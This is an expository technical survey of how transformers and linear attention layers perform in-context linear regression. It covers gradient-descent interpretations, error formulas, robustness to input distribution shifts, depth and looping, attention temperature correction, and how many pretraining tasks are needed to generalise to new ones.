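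In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) constructed weights that make a linear attention layer perform one step of plain gradient descent. They then trained a layer on prompts with ten examples in ten dimensions. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and a layer using their average had the same loss. The trained layer and the gradient step both did worse on test inputs whose scale differed from that of the training inputs, and their errors were the same.

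Their inputs were isotropic, so a plain gradient step was enough. For Σ_S = diag(1, 0.01), a plain step with learning rate 1 and infinitely many examples would recover all of the first coefficient but only 1 per cent of the second. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, derived the same optimal weights as Zhang and colleagues for general covariances, and interpreted the term tr(Σ_S)/N as a regulariser that adapts to prompt length. Zhang and colleagues also proved that training reaches this optimum, which Ahn, Cheng and colleagues did not.

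### The error on a new prompt

For a noiseless task with coefficient vector w, the expected squared error of the trained layer is

wᵀΣ_S(I − Γ⁻¹Σ_S)²w + (1/M) · [wᵀΣ_S³Γ⁻²w + tr(Σ_S²Γ⁻²) · wᵀΣ_Sw].

The part divided by M comes from sampling noise in the test prompt, and it disappears as the prompt grows. The other part, the bias from shrinkage, is of order 1/N² and does not depend on M, so a longer test prompt cannot remove it. The formula holds for every w, including task vectors very unlikely in pretraining.

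Averaged over w from N(0, I), Zhang and colleagues bound the error by

(d + 1) · tr(Σ_S)/M + (1 + 2d + d²κ) · tr(Σ_S)/N²,

where κ is the condition number of Σ_S, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. The error can therefore grow with the dimension, the total variance of the inputs and the inequality of the spectrum.

The dependence on κ is often much weaker than the bound suggests. For Σ_S = diag(1, 0.01), N = 40 and infinitely many test examples, the bound is 0.26 but the exact error is 0.0075. The bound doesn't account for the fact that shrinkage can at most reduce a coefficient to zero, which adds little error along a direction with variance 0.01. The error would be larger if the query varied mainly in that direction, rising to about 0.52 if the query's two variances were swapped.

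For Σ_S = I, the formula simplifies. Γ is (1 + (d + 1)/N) · I, and the squared error relative to ‖w‖² is

[(d + 1)/M + (d + 1)²/N²] / (1 + (d + 1)/N)².

With d = 20 and N = 40, Γ equals 1.525 · I, so the layer shrinks every coefficient by about a third. The table shows the relative error for several prompt lengths. Predicting zero for every input gives a relative error of 1.

| Examples in the test prompt | Layer, N = 40 | Layer, N = 400 | Layer, N unlimited | Least squares |
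|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.570 | 0.950 | 1.050 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.344 | 0.476 | 0.525 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.209 | 0.192 | 0.210 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.141 | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0 |
| unlimited | 0.119 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike least squares, the layer pretrained on prompts of 40 examples still has an error of 0.119 when the test prompt has unlimited examples. Longer pretraining prompts lower this error to 0.0025, but they make predictions from short test prompts worse. This happens because Γ gives the best amount of shrinkage for prompts of the pretraining length, N. With 20 examples in the test prompt, a layer pretrained with unlimited N applies no shrinkage and does worse than predicting zero.

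Noise in the test outputs reduces the advantage of least squares over the layer. If the noise has variance σ², and N and M are both 40, it adds 0.215σ² to the layer's excess risk, while least squares has an excess risk of 1.05σ². The layer is then better whenever ‖w‖² is below about 2.4σ², because its shrinkage suppresses noise as a ridge penalty would. But the pretraining tasks have an average ‖w‖² of 20, so least squares is far better for typical tasks when σ² = 1.

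Garg and colleagues' full transformer had almost no error after 40 examples of the same kind, so it must do something a single linear attention layer cannot.

### Outputs that are not linear in the inputs

The derivation does not require the test outputs to be linear in the inputs, so Zhang and colleagues also give the error when yᵢ is any function of xᵢ, with or without noise, as long as the inputs have the pretraining distribution and the relevant moments are finite. As M and N grow, the layer's coefficient vector approaches Σ_S⁻¹E[yx], the coefficients of the best linear predictor without an intercept. The error is that predictor's error plus two terms of order 1/M and 1/N².

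If x is standard normal and y = x³, the layer approaches the line 3x, which has a squared error of 6. For the earlier parabola y = x², the average of yx is zero, so the layer predicts zero everywhere and has a squared error of 3. The best line is the constant 1, with a squared error of 2, but the layer can't represent it because it has no intercept.

Training on nonlinear functions does not help a single layer much. Mahankali and colleagues use standard normal inputs and draw the pretraining functions from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as neural networks with random Gaussian weights. The best weights still perform one gradient step on a linear regression loss, and only the learning rate changes. The architecture prevents the layer from using more complex structure in the outputs.

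### What deeper transformers can represent

One linear attention layer can take one gradient step, and Ahn and colleagues prove that L layers with suitable weights take L preconditioned gradient steps on the examples in the prompt, with a separate preconditioner in each layer. Repeated steps approach the least squares solution without any layer inverting a matrix.

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, extend such constructions to other estimators. Their attention layers use the ReLU function max(t, 0) instead of the softmax. Since t = max(t, 0) − max(−t, 0), two such heads can reproduce one linear head. Their constructions include:

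- Ridge regression and least squares. The number of layers is about 2κ · log(R/2ε), where ε is the permitted error in the prediction and R bounds the size of the inputs times that of the coefficients. Here κ is the condition number of the prompt's sample covariance after adding the penalty λ to its eigenvalues.
- The Lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients and so sets many of them to zero. The number of layers grows as 1/ε.
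- Repeated gradient steps on many other convex losses, with one attention layer for each step. Small errors in the individual steps add up only linearly with depth.

If the eigenvalues of the sample covariance lie between 0.1 and 1, with R = 10 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 126 layers for least squares. With a ridge penalty of 0.1 it gives 70, since the penalty reduces κ from 10 to 5.5. These are upper limits for one construction, and other algorithms can be faster.

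Bai and colleagues also construct a transformer that chooses its own ridge penalty by validation on held-out examples from the prompt. In an experiment, they trained a single transformer on tasks with two noise levels. With 20 examples in the prompt, it came close to the lowest possible error at both levels and did better than ridge regression with any fixed penalty.

Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, find that when all prompts share the same input covariance, adding linear attention layers helps only if the prompts are short. This fits the error formula above, in which the error of a single layer goes to zero as M and N grow.

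### Representing an algorithm and learning it

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may end at other weights, as it does even for the single layer. That layer could represent Σ_S⁻¹ exactly, which would give zero error on unlimited noiseless examples. Training on prompts of length N leads to Γ⁻¹ instead, because Γ⁻¹ has the lower error on those prompts.

Less has been proved about where training ends when the model has several layers. Ahn and colleagues prove that the weights that implement preconditioned gradient descent, with each preconditioner proportional to Σ_S⁻¹, include points where the gradient of the training loss is arbitrarily small, but such points need not be minima. In their experiments, three-layer models approached these weights, and the loss fell almost to zero. However, Ahn and colleagues had fixed most of the weights in advance and trained only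 the blocks that serve as preconditioners, which restricted the models to gradient-based algorithms.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained two-layer and five-layer models without this restriction. Both had lower errors than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Their behaviour closely matched a variant of gradient descent called GD++, which also multiplies the inputs by I − γXᵀX at each step. This makes the variances in different directions more equal. With γ = 0.5, for example, eigenvalues of 1 and 0.25 in XᵀX become 0.25 and 0.19, so their ratio falls from 4 to 1.3 and the next gradient step makes similar progress in both directions. The experimenters had not built this correction into the weights, so the models must have learned it during training.

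Two models that make similar errors may still use different algorithms. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, Hagiwara (2026) constructed a two-layer transformer that fits a line with an intercept to a single input variable. It computes the least squares formula without gradient steps. The formula divides by the variance of the prompt's inputs, and the transformer does this with layer normalisation, a standard component that divides a column's entries by their standard deviation.

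Hagiwara then trained ten transformers of this size to output the least squares prediction. All ten had low test errors, between 0.0006 and 0.0027. To see whether they used the constructed mechanism, Hagiwara measured how closely the divisor in the second layer's normalisation followed the variance of the prompt's inputs. The correlation between their reciprocals exceeded 0.9 in only two runs. In the run with the lowest error it was 0.51, and in another it was about zero. Most of the models therefore produced nearly the same predictions in some other way.

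The test prompts in this experiment came from the same distribution as the training prompts, and any method that fits that distribution well gives similar answers on it. Least squares would give the correct line for inputs of any variance, but a model that matches least squares only at the variances used in training may give the wrong line at other variances.

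## When the inputs in the prompt change

The pretrained attention layer predicts x_queryᵀ Γ⁻¹ · (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, where Γ⁻¹ is an approximate inverse of the pretraining covariance Σ_S. Zhang and colleagues use this formula to calculate what happens when the inputs in a test prompt follow a different distribution. If the test prompt is long and its outputs have no noise, the average product of output and input is close to Σ_T w, where Σ_T is the covariance of the examples in that prompt. If the pretraining prompts were long too, the prediction is

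ŷ ≈ x_queryᵀ Σ_S⁻¹ Σ_T w.

It is correct for every query if Σ_T equals Σ_S, and in general wrong otherwise.

### A different query

Under query shift, the examples still have covariance Σ_S, so the two matrices cancel. With long prompts, the prediction is therefore correct for any query.

With shorter prompts, tripling the query inputs multiplies both the squared error and the squared output by nine, so the relative error does not change.

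A query that depends on the examples can still cause a failure when the prompt is short. Suppose a prompt has 10 examples in 20 dimensions, and the query is orthogonal to all of them. After isotropic pretraining, Γ⁻¹ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so every example has zero similarity to the query and the layer predicts zero. Garg and colleagues had seen the same behaviour in a full transformer, and the minimum-norm interpolator also predicts zero. If tasks are equally likely to point in any direction, no method can do better on average, because the examples contain no information about the task along the query's direction.

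Zhang and colleagues state this result for any pretraining covariance, but it can fail if the variances are unequal. An example at (1, 0.1) and a query at (−0.1, 1) are orthogonal, but with Σ_S = diag(1, 0.01) and long pretraining prompts, the layer computes their similarity as −0.1 + 100 × 0.1 = 9.9. If this is the only example in the prompt, the layer predicts 9.9 times the example's output.

### Different examples

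If all the inputs in the prompt are multiplied by c, the outputs wᵀx also grow by a factor of c, so the average product of output and input grows by a factor of c². Since Γ⁻¹ does not change, the layer predicts c² times the correct output. Its squared error, relative to the squared output, is (c² − 1)². For doubled inputs this is 9, whereas predicting zero would give 1. Least squares is unaffected because it inverts the sample covariance of the current prompt.

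The table gives this relative error for isotropic pretraining with d = 20.

| Inputs multiplied by | N = 40, M = 40 | N = 40, M unlimited | N and M unlimited | Least squares, M = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 42 | 24 | 64 | 0 |

The shrinkage from short pretraining prompts happens to offset part of the error when the inputs are too large, but a layer that receives doubled inputs still does much worse than one that ignores the prompt.

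If the variances change by different factors, the layer multiplies each coefficient by the ratio of test variance to pretraining variance in its direction. For Σ_S = diag(1, 0.01) and a test prompt with the two variances swapped, the second coefficient is 100 times too large. The same ratios appear in the excess risk of least squares under covariate shift, where they multiply a variance term that shrinks as the sample grows. In the layer, they cause a bias that remains however many examples the prompt contains.

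### Varying the covariance during pretraining

Pretraining on prompts with many different covariances does not solve the problem, because even the best weights for a single layer then give poor predictions. Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient flow still finds those weights, at least for diagonal covariance matrices with independent entries.

With long prompts, the layer can store only one number a for each direction. If the inputs of a prompt have variance λ there, the layer multiplies the true coefficient by aλ, and the squared error is proportional to λ(1 − aλ)². The average over pretraining prompts is smallest at

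a = E[λ²]/E[λ³].

Zhang and colleagues draw each variance from an exponential distribution with mean 1, so E[λ²] = 2 and E[λ³] = 6. This gives a = 1/3, so the layer multiplies the coefficient by λ/3. Since λ averages 1, the average prediction for a given query is one third of the correct output. The coefficient is correct only along directions with a variance of 3, and 95 per cent of the variances are smaller. The large variances keep a small because they would otherwise cause the largest errors.

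Varied pretraining does help. On such prompts, the average squared error of a layer pretrained on the identity covariance is 3 times that of predicting zero, while the error of the layer with a = 1/3 is 1/3 that of predicting zero. But no single a is right for all prompts, so more pretraining cannot reduce the error further.

A full transformer is not limited to one number per direction. Zhang and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on 20-dimensional tasks, using prompts of 40, 70 or 100 examples. They pretrained some models only on isotropic inputs and others on inputs with variances drawn from an exponential distribution. The inputs in the test prompts had variances drawn from the same distribution and multiplied by 1, 4 or 9.

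The models pretrained on isotropic inputs handled random variances at scale 1 but failed at scales 4 and 9. The models pretrained on random variances did better at the higher scales, especially those with longer pretraining prompts, but even they did not match least squares at scale 9.

### Prompts longer than those in pretraining

In the same experiments, the error rose sharply when a test prompt contained more examples than the pretraining prompts did. This happened with both kinds of pretraining and on both fixed and random covariances. By contrast, the single linear layer averages over the examples, so its expected error falls steadily as M grows.

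Zhang and colleagues suspect that GPT-2's positional encodings cause its trouble with prompts longer than those in pretraining. The model learns a vector for each position in the prompt and adds it to the representation of the input at that position. Training updates a position's vector only when a prompt is long enough to reach it. If pretraining stops at 40 examples, the vectors for later positions keep their random starting values, and every further example adds random numbers to the calculation.

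Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they cite concurrent work in which removing the positional encodings improved predictions from longer prompts. They could not explain why the rise in error was smaller for inputs with higher variance.

### What depth adds

With several attention layers, a model can take several gradient steps on the prompt. If the prompt is noiseless and its inputs have sample variance s along some direction, one gradient step of size η multiplies the error in the coefficient along that direction by 1 − ηs, so L steps multiply it by (1 − ηs)^L. The table shows the absolute value of this factor for ten steps.

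| Variance s | Error left with η = 0.5 | Error left with η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 58 | 0 |
| 9 | about 276,000 | 0.11 |

The steps converge only if ηs is below 2. With η = 0.5, the variance must be below 4, and above 4 every additional layer makes the prediction worse. A single step at s = 9 would have multiplied the error by only 3.5. The smaller step size converges for variances below 10, but it needs more layers to reach the same accuracy at s = 1.

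*Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) shows that softmax attention can also take gradient steps. For very long prompts, a softmax layer with suitable weights takes one step, and a stack of K layers takes K steps. In the paper's experiments, attention matched gradient descent almost exactly with a few hundred examples in the prompt.

The step size that a trained model uses depends on its pretraining data. Bordelon and colleagues analyse deep linear attention in which all layers share the same weights. If every pretraining prompt has the same covariance Σ_S, each layer learns to multiply its step by Σ_S⁻¹. On long prompts with another covariance, L layers then multiply the coefficient error by the matrix

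(I − Σ_S⁻¹Σ_T)^L.

For doubled inputs, Σ_S⁻¹Σ_T is 4I and the relative squared error is 9^L, which is 9 for one layer (as above), 729 for three and about 3.5 billion for ten. For halved inputs, the relative error falls with depth, from 0.56 with one layer to 0.003 with ten. Bordelon and colleagues also rotated the test covariance away from the pretraining covariance, and the error rose with the angle at every depth they tried.

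A model pretrained on prompts whose covariances have the same eigenvalues but random orientations learns plain gradient descent with one step size for all directions, because no stored matrix fits every orientation. Depth then helps even with unlimited examples. If the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.1, one layer leaves about 90 per cent of the error in the weak direction (eigenvalue 0.1), while ten layers leave about 16 per cent there and about 1.5 per cent in the strong direction.

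This model handles any rotation of the inputs but is still sensitive to their scale, because a model can only be robust to the kinds of variation that its pretraining prompts contained. Training ten layers on these eigenvalues leads to a step size of about 1.65, because a large step speeds up learning in the weak direction. Doubling the inputs raises the larger eigenvalue to 4, and the ten layers then multiply the error in that direction by about 31 million.

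### How many layers a range of variances needs

Pretraining on a range of scales forces the model to use steps that work for all of them. *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) calculates how many layers this takes. Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest input variance the model should handle. A model whose attention layers are restricted to preconditioned gradient steps needs at least on the order of √κ layers, and one with unrestricted attention layers needs at least on the order of log κ.

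For variances between 1 and 9, the best single step size is 0.2. Each layer then leaves at most 80 per cent of the error, so reducing the error to 0.001 takes 31 layers. If each layer has its own step size, set using the roots of a Chebyshev polynomial, 11 layers are enough. Newton's method for inverting a matrix, which unrestricted attention can carry out, squares the remaining error at every step, so it needs only five.

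No model of finite depth predicts accurately at every input scale. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that, for any weights in an L-layer model of the restricted kind, multiplying the prompt's inputs by some factor between 1 and 36L² makes the prediction off by at least 25 per cent. For unrestricted layers, the factor lies between 1 and 2^L. The proof covers both linear and ReLU attention.

### Sharing weights between layers

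Separate step sizes reduce the number of layers needed but can make a model unreliable at variances between those it was trained on. Consider two layers and pretraining prompts with variance 1 or 9 in all directions. Step sizes of 1 and 1/9 remove the whole error in both cases, because one of the two factors 1 − ηs is always zero. At a variance of 5, however, the product is −4 × 0.44, or about −1.8, so the relative squared error is 3.2, even though the pretraining loss is zero.

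A looped transformer applies the same layer repeatedly, so it has to use the same step size in every loop. With two loops, the best step size for these prompts is about 0.156, which gives a relative squared error of 0.51 at variance 1, 0.002 at variance 5 and 0.03 at variance 9. With ten loops, the largest of these errors falls to about 0.014.

Gatmiry and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. For certain pretraining distributions, a multilayer model can reach the lowest possible pretraining loss and still have a test loss that grows as 9^(L−1). A tiny change in the distribution of the covariances can cause substantial error. They prove only that such optimal weights exist, and training may find better ones.

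For looped models, the test loss provably stays small on any distribution of covariances within a slightly narrower range than the pretraining range, given enough loops. The pretraining prompts must include variances near the top of the range in every direction. These high variances limit the step size, so a model rarely trained on them may learn steps that are too large.

The experiments used 10-dimensional inputs, 20 examples per prompt, and two, five or nine pretraining variances spread between 1 and 8. At test time, the variances differed from the pretraining ones by up to 0.5. The looped models had lower errors than the multilayer ones in every setting, and the gap was largest with two pretraining variances.

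A transformer with shared weights can still predict poorly outside the pretraining range. *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023) tested a looped transformer on inputs multiplied by 3, which raises their variance ninefold. According to the paper, the looped model tends to find simpler solutions than an ordinary transformer. This tendency reduced the double descent peak on noisy tasks, but it could hurt predictions when the inputs changed scale.

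Users can detect some of these failures from the prompt. In a restricted linear model, each layer updates the residuals on the examples along with the prediction for the query. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that when the residuals are small enough, the prediction is close to the correct output, so users can stop at the first layer where the residuals are that small. Residuals that grow from layer to layer indicate that the steps are too large.

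### Other shifts in full transformers

*A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, 2023) is an early comparison of how well transformers and a simpler architecture tolerate shifts. The simpler architecture passes each example through a small network, averages the results, and uses further networks to turn the average and the query into a prediction. It ignores the order of the examples, which suits the task. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz trained both on 10-dimensional standard normal inputs, then tested them on inputs with a mean of 2 in every coordinate for the mild shift and 4 for the severe one.

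Even the mild shift raises the second moment along the direction of the mean from 1 to 41, so a single linear attention layer would overestimate the coefficient in that direction by a factor of 41. It also raises the average squared length of an input from 10 to 50, and only about one in four million pretraining inputs is at least that long.

On unshifted inputs, the transformers came closer to least squares than the simpler networks did. Under the mild shift, the transformers' error rose more gradually, while the simpler networks became erratic. Under the severe shift, neither kind of model learned from its prompt. A model's ranking on unshifted prompts did not predict its ranking on shifted ones.

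Ahuja and Lopez-Paz show that the predictor with the lowest pretraining loss matches least squares on noiseless tasks and ridge regression on noisy ones, for every prompt that pretraining could produce. Normally distributed inputs can take any value, so those prompts include the shifted ones, and none of the models would have failed if perfectly trained. But prompts like the shifted ones are so rare in pretraining that errors on them hardly affect the loss.

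The more recent *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty* (Cao, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports much more favourable results. It compares 12-layer transformers, trained on many kinds of regression data, with least squares, ridge regression and regression that minimises absolute errors. When the inputs followed a skewed gamma distribution, or when each input was correlated with the one before it, the transformers performed about as well as least squares. When the coefficients were all positive and exponentially distributed, the transformers had lower errors than every other method for prompts of up to about 30 examples. When the noise had infinite variance, the transformers kept improving with more examples, while least squares and ridge regression did not.

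In the input experiments, however, Cao and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same distribution. Their results show that a transformer can learn to handle unusual inputs, but not that it can handle kinds of inputs it was not trained on. If the other experiments had the same design, the advantage on positive coefficients may come from pretraining rather than from what the model infers from the prompt.

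Another weakness of the comparison under skewed noise is that the competing methods, as described, have no intercept, even though several of the noise distributions have a positive mean (2 for the gamma noise). A transformer can learn to add the average noise to every prediction, so part of its lead may come from a constant that an intercept would also have provided.

### Correcting the attention temperature

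A user who cannot retrain a model may still be able to correct it at test time. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, study the attention temperature τ, a number by which an attention layer divides its similarity scores before applying the softmax. A higher attention temperature spreads attention more evenly over the examples. It differs from the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its words.

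The theory replaces the softmax with an approximation that is linear in the scores and subtracts the mean of the inputs. In this model, a shift in the mean alone therefore does no harm, but a change in covariance does. The expected squared error is p/τ² − q/τ + r, where τ is the temperature and p, q and r depend on the weights and the test distribution. If p and q are positive, the error is lowest at τ = 2p/q.

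Suppose pretraining used τ = 1 with isotropic inputs of variance 1, and that the test inputs have variance a in every direction, the task vectors have covariance bI and the noise has variance σ². The formula then becomes

τ = a + (a·d + σ²/b)/M.

For long prompts, the best temperature is a, which cancels the excess in the prediction. The other terms add shrinkage to compensate for sampling noise in short prompts. With d = 20, M = 40, doubled inputs and no noise, the best temperature is 4 + 80/40 = 6, and it reduces the relative squared error from 17 to 0.33. With 400 examples, the best temperature is 4.2 and the error falls from 9.8 to 0.05.

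The derivation assumes Gaussian data, many dimensions and examples, covariance eigenvalues that are neither close to zero nor very large, and weights that approximate ridge regression on the pretraining distribution. It also requires knowing the test distribution.

A single temperature cannot correct different changes in different directions. When pretraining and tasks are isotropic and prompts are long, the best temperature is tr(Σ_T³)/tr(Σ_T²), which is 8.9 for Σ_T = diag(9, 1). This temperature reduces the relative error from 58 to 0.08, but the layer now recovers only 11 per cent of the second coefficient, so it would predict poorly for a query that varies mainly in the second direction.

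In deep linear attention, dividing the scores by a temperature τ in every layer also divides the step size by τ. Ten steps of size 0.5 at variance 9 multiplied the error by about 276,000, but a temperature of 9 would bring the error back to about 0.001 of its starting value.

If the inputs are numbers that the user can change, rescaling them works better than adjusting the temperature. Dividing all inputs by c makes the coefficients c times as large, and the linear layer still works with larger coefficients. A user could also transform the inputs so that their sample covariance in the prompt is the identity. After isotropic pretraining on long prompts, the layer would then give exactly the least squares prediction. In a language model, the relevant inputs are internal representations, so users cannot transform them this way.

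When the test distribution is unknown, Demir and Doğan suggest estimating the temperature from the scores. They divide the average squared score between different positions by the average score of a position with itself. In the isotropic example, these averages are a²d and ad, so the ratio is a. The temperature can therefore be estimated without knowing the correct answer for the query.

In 50-dimensional simulations where the input covariance changed, using the theoretical temperature brought the simplified model's error back to about that of the best possible estimator. Demir and Doğan also tested Garg and colleagues' 12-layer transformer, which had been pretrained on isotropic inputs, on inputs with three times the variance. Without a correction, its error did not fall steadily as the prompt grew. Adjusting the temperature lowered the error and made it fall more steadily.

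Demir and Doğan also tried the score-based rule on Meta's language model Llama2-7B, which answered science questions after seeing examples, some of which had wrong answers. The adjusted temperature increased the number of correct answers, and the best temperature rose with the share of wrong examples. This experiment changes the labels rather than the inputs, so it tests a different kind of shift. They describe the rule as preliminary because its derivation is less rigorous than the regression formula's.

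## How many pretraining tasks are needed

Zhang and colleagues drew a new task vector for every pretraining prompt, but real pretraining data contain a limited number K of distinct tasks, and many prompts share a task. A model can then reach a low pretraining loss by memorising the K tasks, which does not help it on tasks absent from pretraining.

### Two ideal predictors

Suppose that the task vectors w₁, …, w_K are known and equally likely, and that the noise in the outputs is Gaussian with variance σ². The predictor with the lowest expected squared error averages the known tasks and gives most weight to those that fit the prompt best:

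ŵ = Σₖ pₖwₖ, with pₖ proportional to exp(−Σᵢ (yᵢ − wₖᵀxᵢ)²/(2σ²)).

This is the finite-task predictor. If the tasks come from N(0, I) instead, the best predictor is

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY,

which is ridge regression on the M examples in the prompt with penalty λ = σ²/M. It does not depend on which tasks pretraining happened to contain.

In a one-dimensional example, the known tasks are +1 and −1, and the prompt follows a new task, 0.5. The finite-task formula then reduces to tanh(Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ/σ²), which always lies between −1 and +1. The table gives both estimates for σ² = 1 and a prompt whose squared inputs average 1 and whose noise cancels out.

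| Examples in the prompt | Finite-task predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

After one example, the finite-task predictor is almost right, but only because one example is not enough to distinguish the two pretraining tasks. Further examples make its predictions worse, because +1 fits them better than −1 and the predictor converges to +1.

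With isotropic inputs in higher dimensions, the model's predictions converge to those of the pretraining task nearest to the new one, so it predicts well only if some pretraining task is close. For an average of one pretraining task to lie within 30 degrees of a new task, the model needs about 800 random pretraining tasks in 8 dimensions, 290,000 in 16 and 26 billion in 32.

### The transition in trained transformers

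In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested which of the two predictors a transformer learns. They drew K task vectors from N(0, I) in 8 dimensions and pretrained an eight-layer transformer on prompts of up to 16 examples, with a noise variance of 0.25. Every prompt had new inputs and new noise, but its task was one of the K. The standard training run used 128 million prompts, regardless of K.

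With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the transformer behaved like the finite-task predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, its error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, much faster than the finite-task predictor's did. But it did slightly worse on the pretraining tasks, so it did not reach the lowest possible pretraining loss.

To locate the change more precisely, Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of prompts without adding tasks. With up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra prompts moved the predictions away from ridge regression and towards memorisation, as one would expect from more training on the same tasks. From 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks on, they moved the predictions closer to ridge regression. Doubling the number of training steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold.

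An imprecise memory of the known tasks would not explain these results. The experimenters replaced each known task in the finite-task predictor with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still had a lower error than this modified predictor.

The threshold rose only moderately with dimension, to roughly 2¹⁵ tasks in 16 dimensions and 2¹⁶ in 32. A smaller, four-layer transformer had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold, presumably because larger models can memorise more tasks. Weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, lowered the threshold but made predictions worse.

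### An exact theory for linear attention

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* calculates the effect of K for a single attention layer without the softmax. The layer's trainable weights are essentially the d² entries of the matrix written earlier as the product vA. Training fits them to a fixed set of B prompts by least squares with a vanishing ridge penalty. The inputs have variance 1/d in each direction, so the noiseless outputs have variance 1. Test prompts are as long as pretraining prompts.

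In the calculation, d, N, K and B all grow while N/d, K/d and B/d² stay fixed. The error changes on these scales because estimating one task vector takes on the order of d examples, estimating the covariance of the task vectors takes on the order of d tasks, and fitting d² weights takes on the order of d² prompts. Some steps of the derivation are not rigorous, but simulations with 100 dimensions agree with the results.

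Consider first the number of prompts, with a new task in each. For B above d², the formula simplifies to

squared error = (lowest error the layer can reach) · B/(B − d²).

The error is infinite at B = d² prompts, where the layer has just enough weights to fit every prompt exactly, and it falls again with fewer prompts. This is the double descent of ordinary regression. When the prompts are long, the excess risk equals that of the minimum-norm interpolator with d² dimensions and B samples. For d = 20, the peak is at 400 prompts, and the error comes within 10 per cent of its minimum at 4,400 prompts. A ridge penalty lowers the peak. According to the paper, double descent is unlikely in models that see each prompt only once, as large language models mostly do.

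The effect of K is easiest to see with unlimited prompts. Let c be the average product of output and input in a prompt, rescaled so that it equals the task vector w plus sampling noise. The noise has variance q = (1 + σ²)d/N in each direction. The best matrix for K known tasks turns c into the estimate

R(R + qI)⁻¹c, with R = (1/K) Σₖ wₖwₖᵀ.

If K is below d, the known tasks span only K directions. R is zero in the other directions, so the layer sets those components to zero in its estimate of every task. This doesn't affect the known tasks, which have no components in those directions, but a new task loses on average a fraction 1 − K/d of its squared length. If K is above d, R is invertible, and as the prompts get longer, q goes to zero and the layer recovers every task. With long prompts and little noise, the error on new tasks therefore exceeds the error on known tasks by 1 − K/d until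 K reaches d, after which the two errors are equal.

Shorter prompts smooth out this transition. The table gives the excess risk for N = 2d, negligible noise and unlimited pretraining prompts.

| Tasks per dimension, K/d | Known tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| unlimited | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When the number of pretraining tasks K is large, the gap in performance between K tasks and unlimited tasks shrinks in proportion to d/K, where d is the dimension. In 20 dimensions, 200 tasks are therefore nearly as good as unlimited tasks. The finite-task predictor would need a number of tasks that grows exponentially with d to do as well.

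The layer needs so few tasks because it stores only their covariance and cannot memorise them individually. If the pretraining tasks are +1 and −1, then R = 1, as for tasks drawn from N(0, 1), and on long prompts the layer correctly estimates the new task as 0.5. The result assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the pretraining tasks. Letey and colleagues show that if their covariance differs, more pretraining tasks can raise the error.

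Experiments with full transformers reproduced both effects. In models with two or three blocks of softmax attention and ordinary network layers, the position of the double descent peak scaled roughly as d², with fitted exponents of 2.13 and 2.08. In the two-block model, the gap between new and known tasks almost vanished when K was slightly below d, in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions.

Two differences may explain why this result seems to conflict with the threshold of Raventós and colleagues, which was about 2,000 tasks per dimension or more. First, the two-block model was trained on only 10d² distinct prompts, or 4,000 in 20 dimensions, while their transformer was trained on 128 million. The two-block model may not have had enough data to learn the finite-task predictor. Second, its threshold marks where new tasks become about as easy as known ones, while theirs marks where further training stops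 favouring memorisation.

### Bounds on the number of tasks

*How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound that also covers inputs with unequal variances. It assumes Gaussian inputs with a fixed covariance, tasks drawn from an isotropic Gaussian, and a new task in every prompt, so K equals B. The model is a single linear layer, and training the product vA directly makes the problem convex. Stochastic gradient descent uses each prompt once, with step sizes that shrink over time.

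Compared with the best possible weights, the layer's additional error has two parts. One comes from the starting point and decays exponentially along each direction. The other comes from the randomness of the tasks, and is at most of order

(signal variance + σ²) · D · log(K)/K.

Here D is an effective dimension. Each of the d² weights links one direction of the query to one direction of c, and the product of the variances in these two directions determines how fast the weight is learned. Weights learned by the end of training each count as 1 in D, and the others count for much less.

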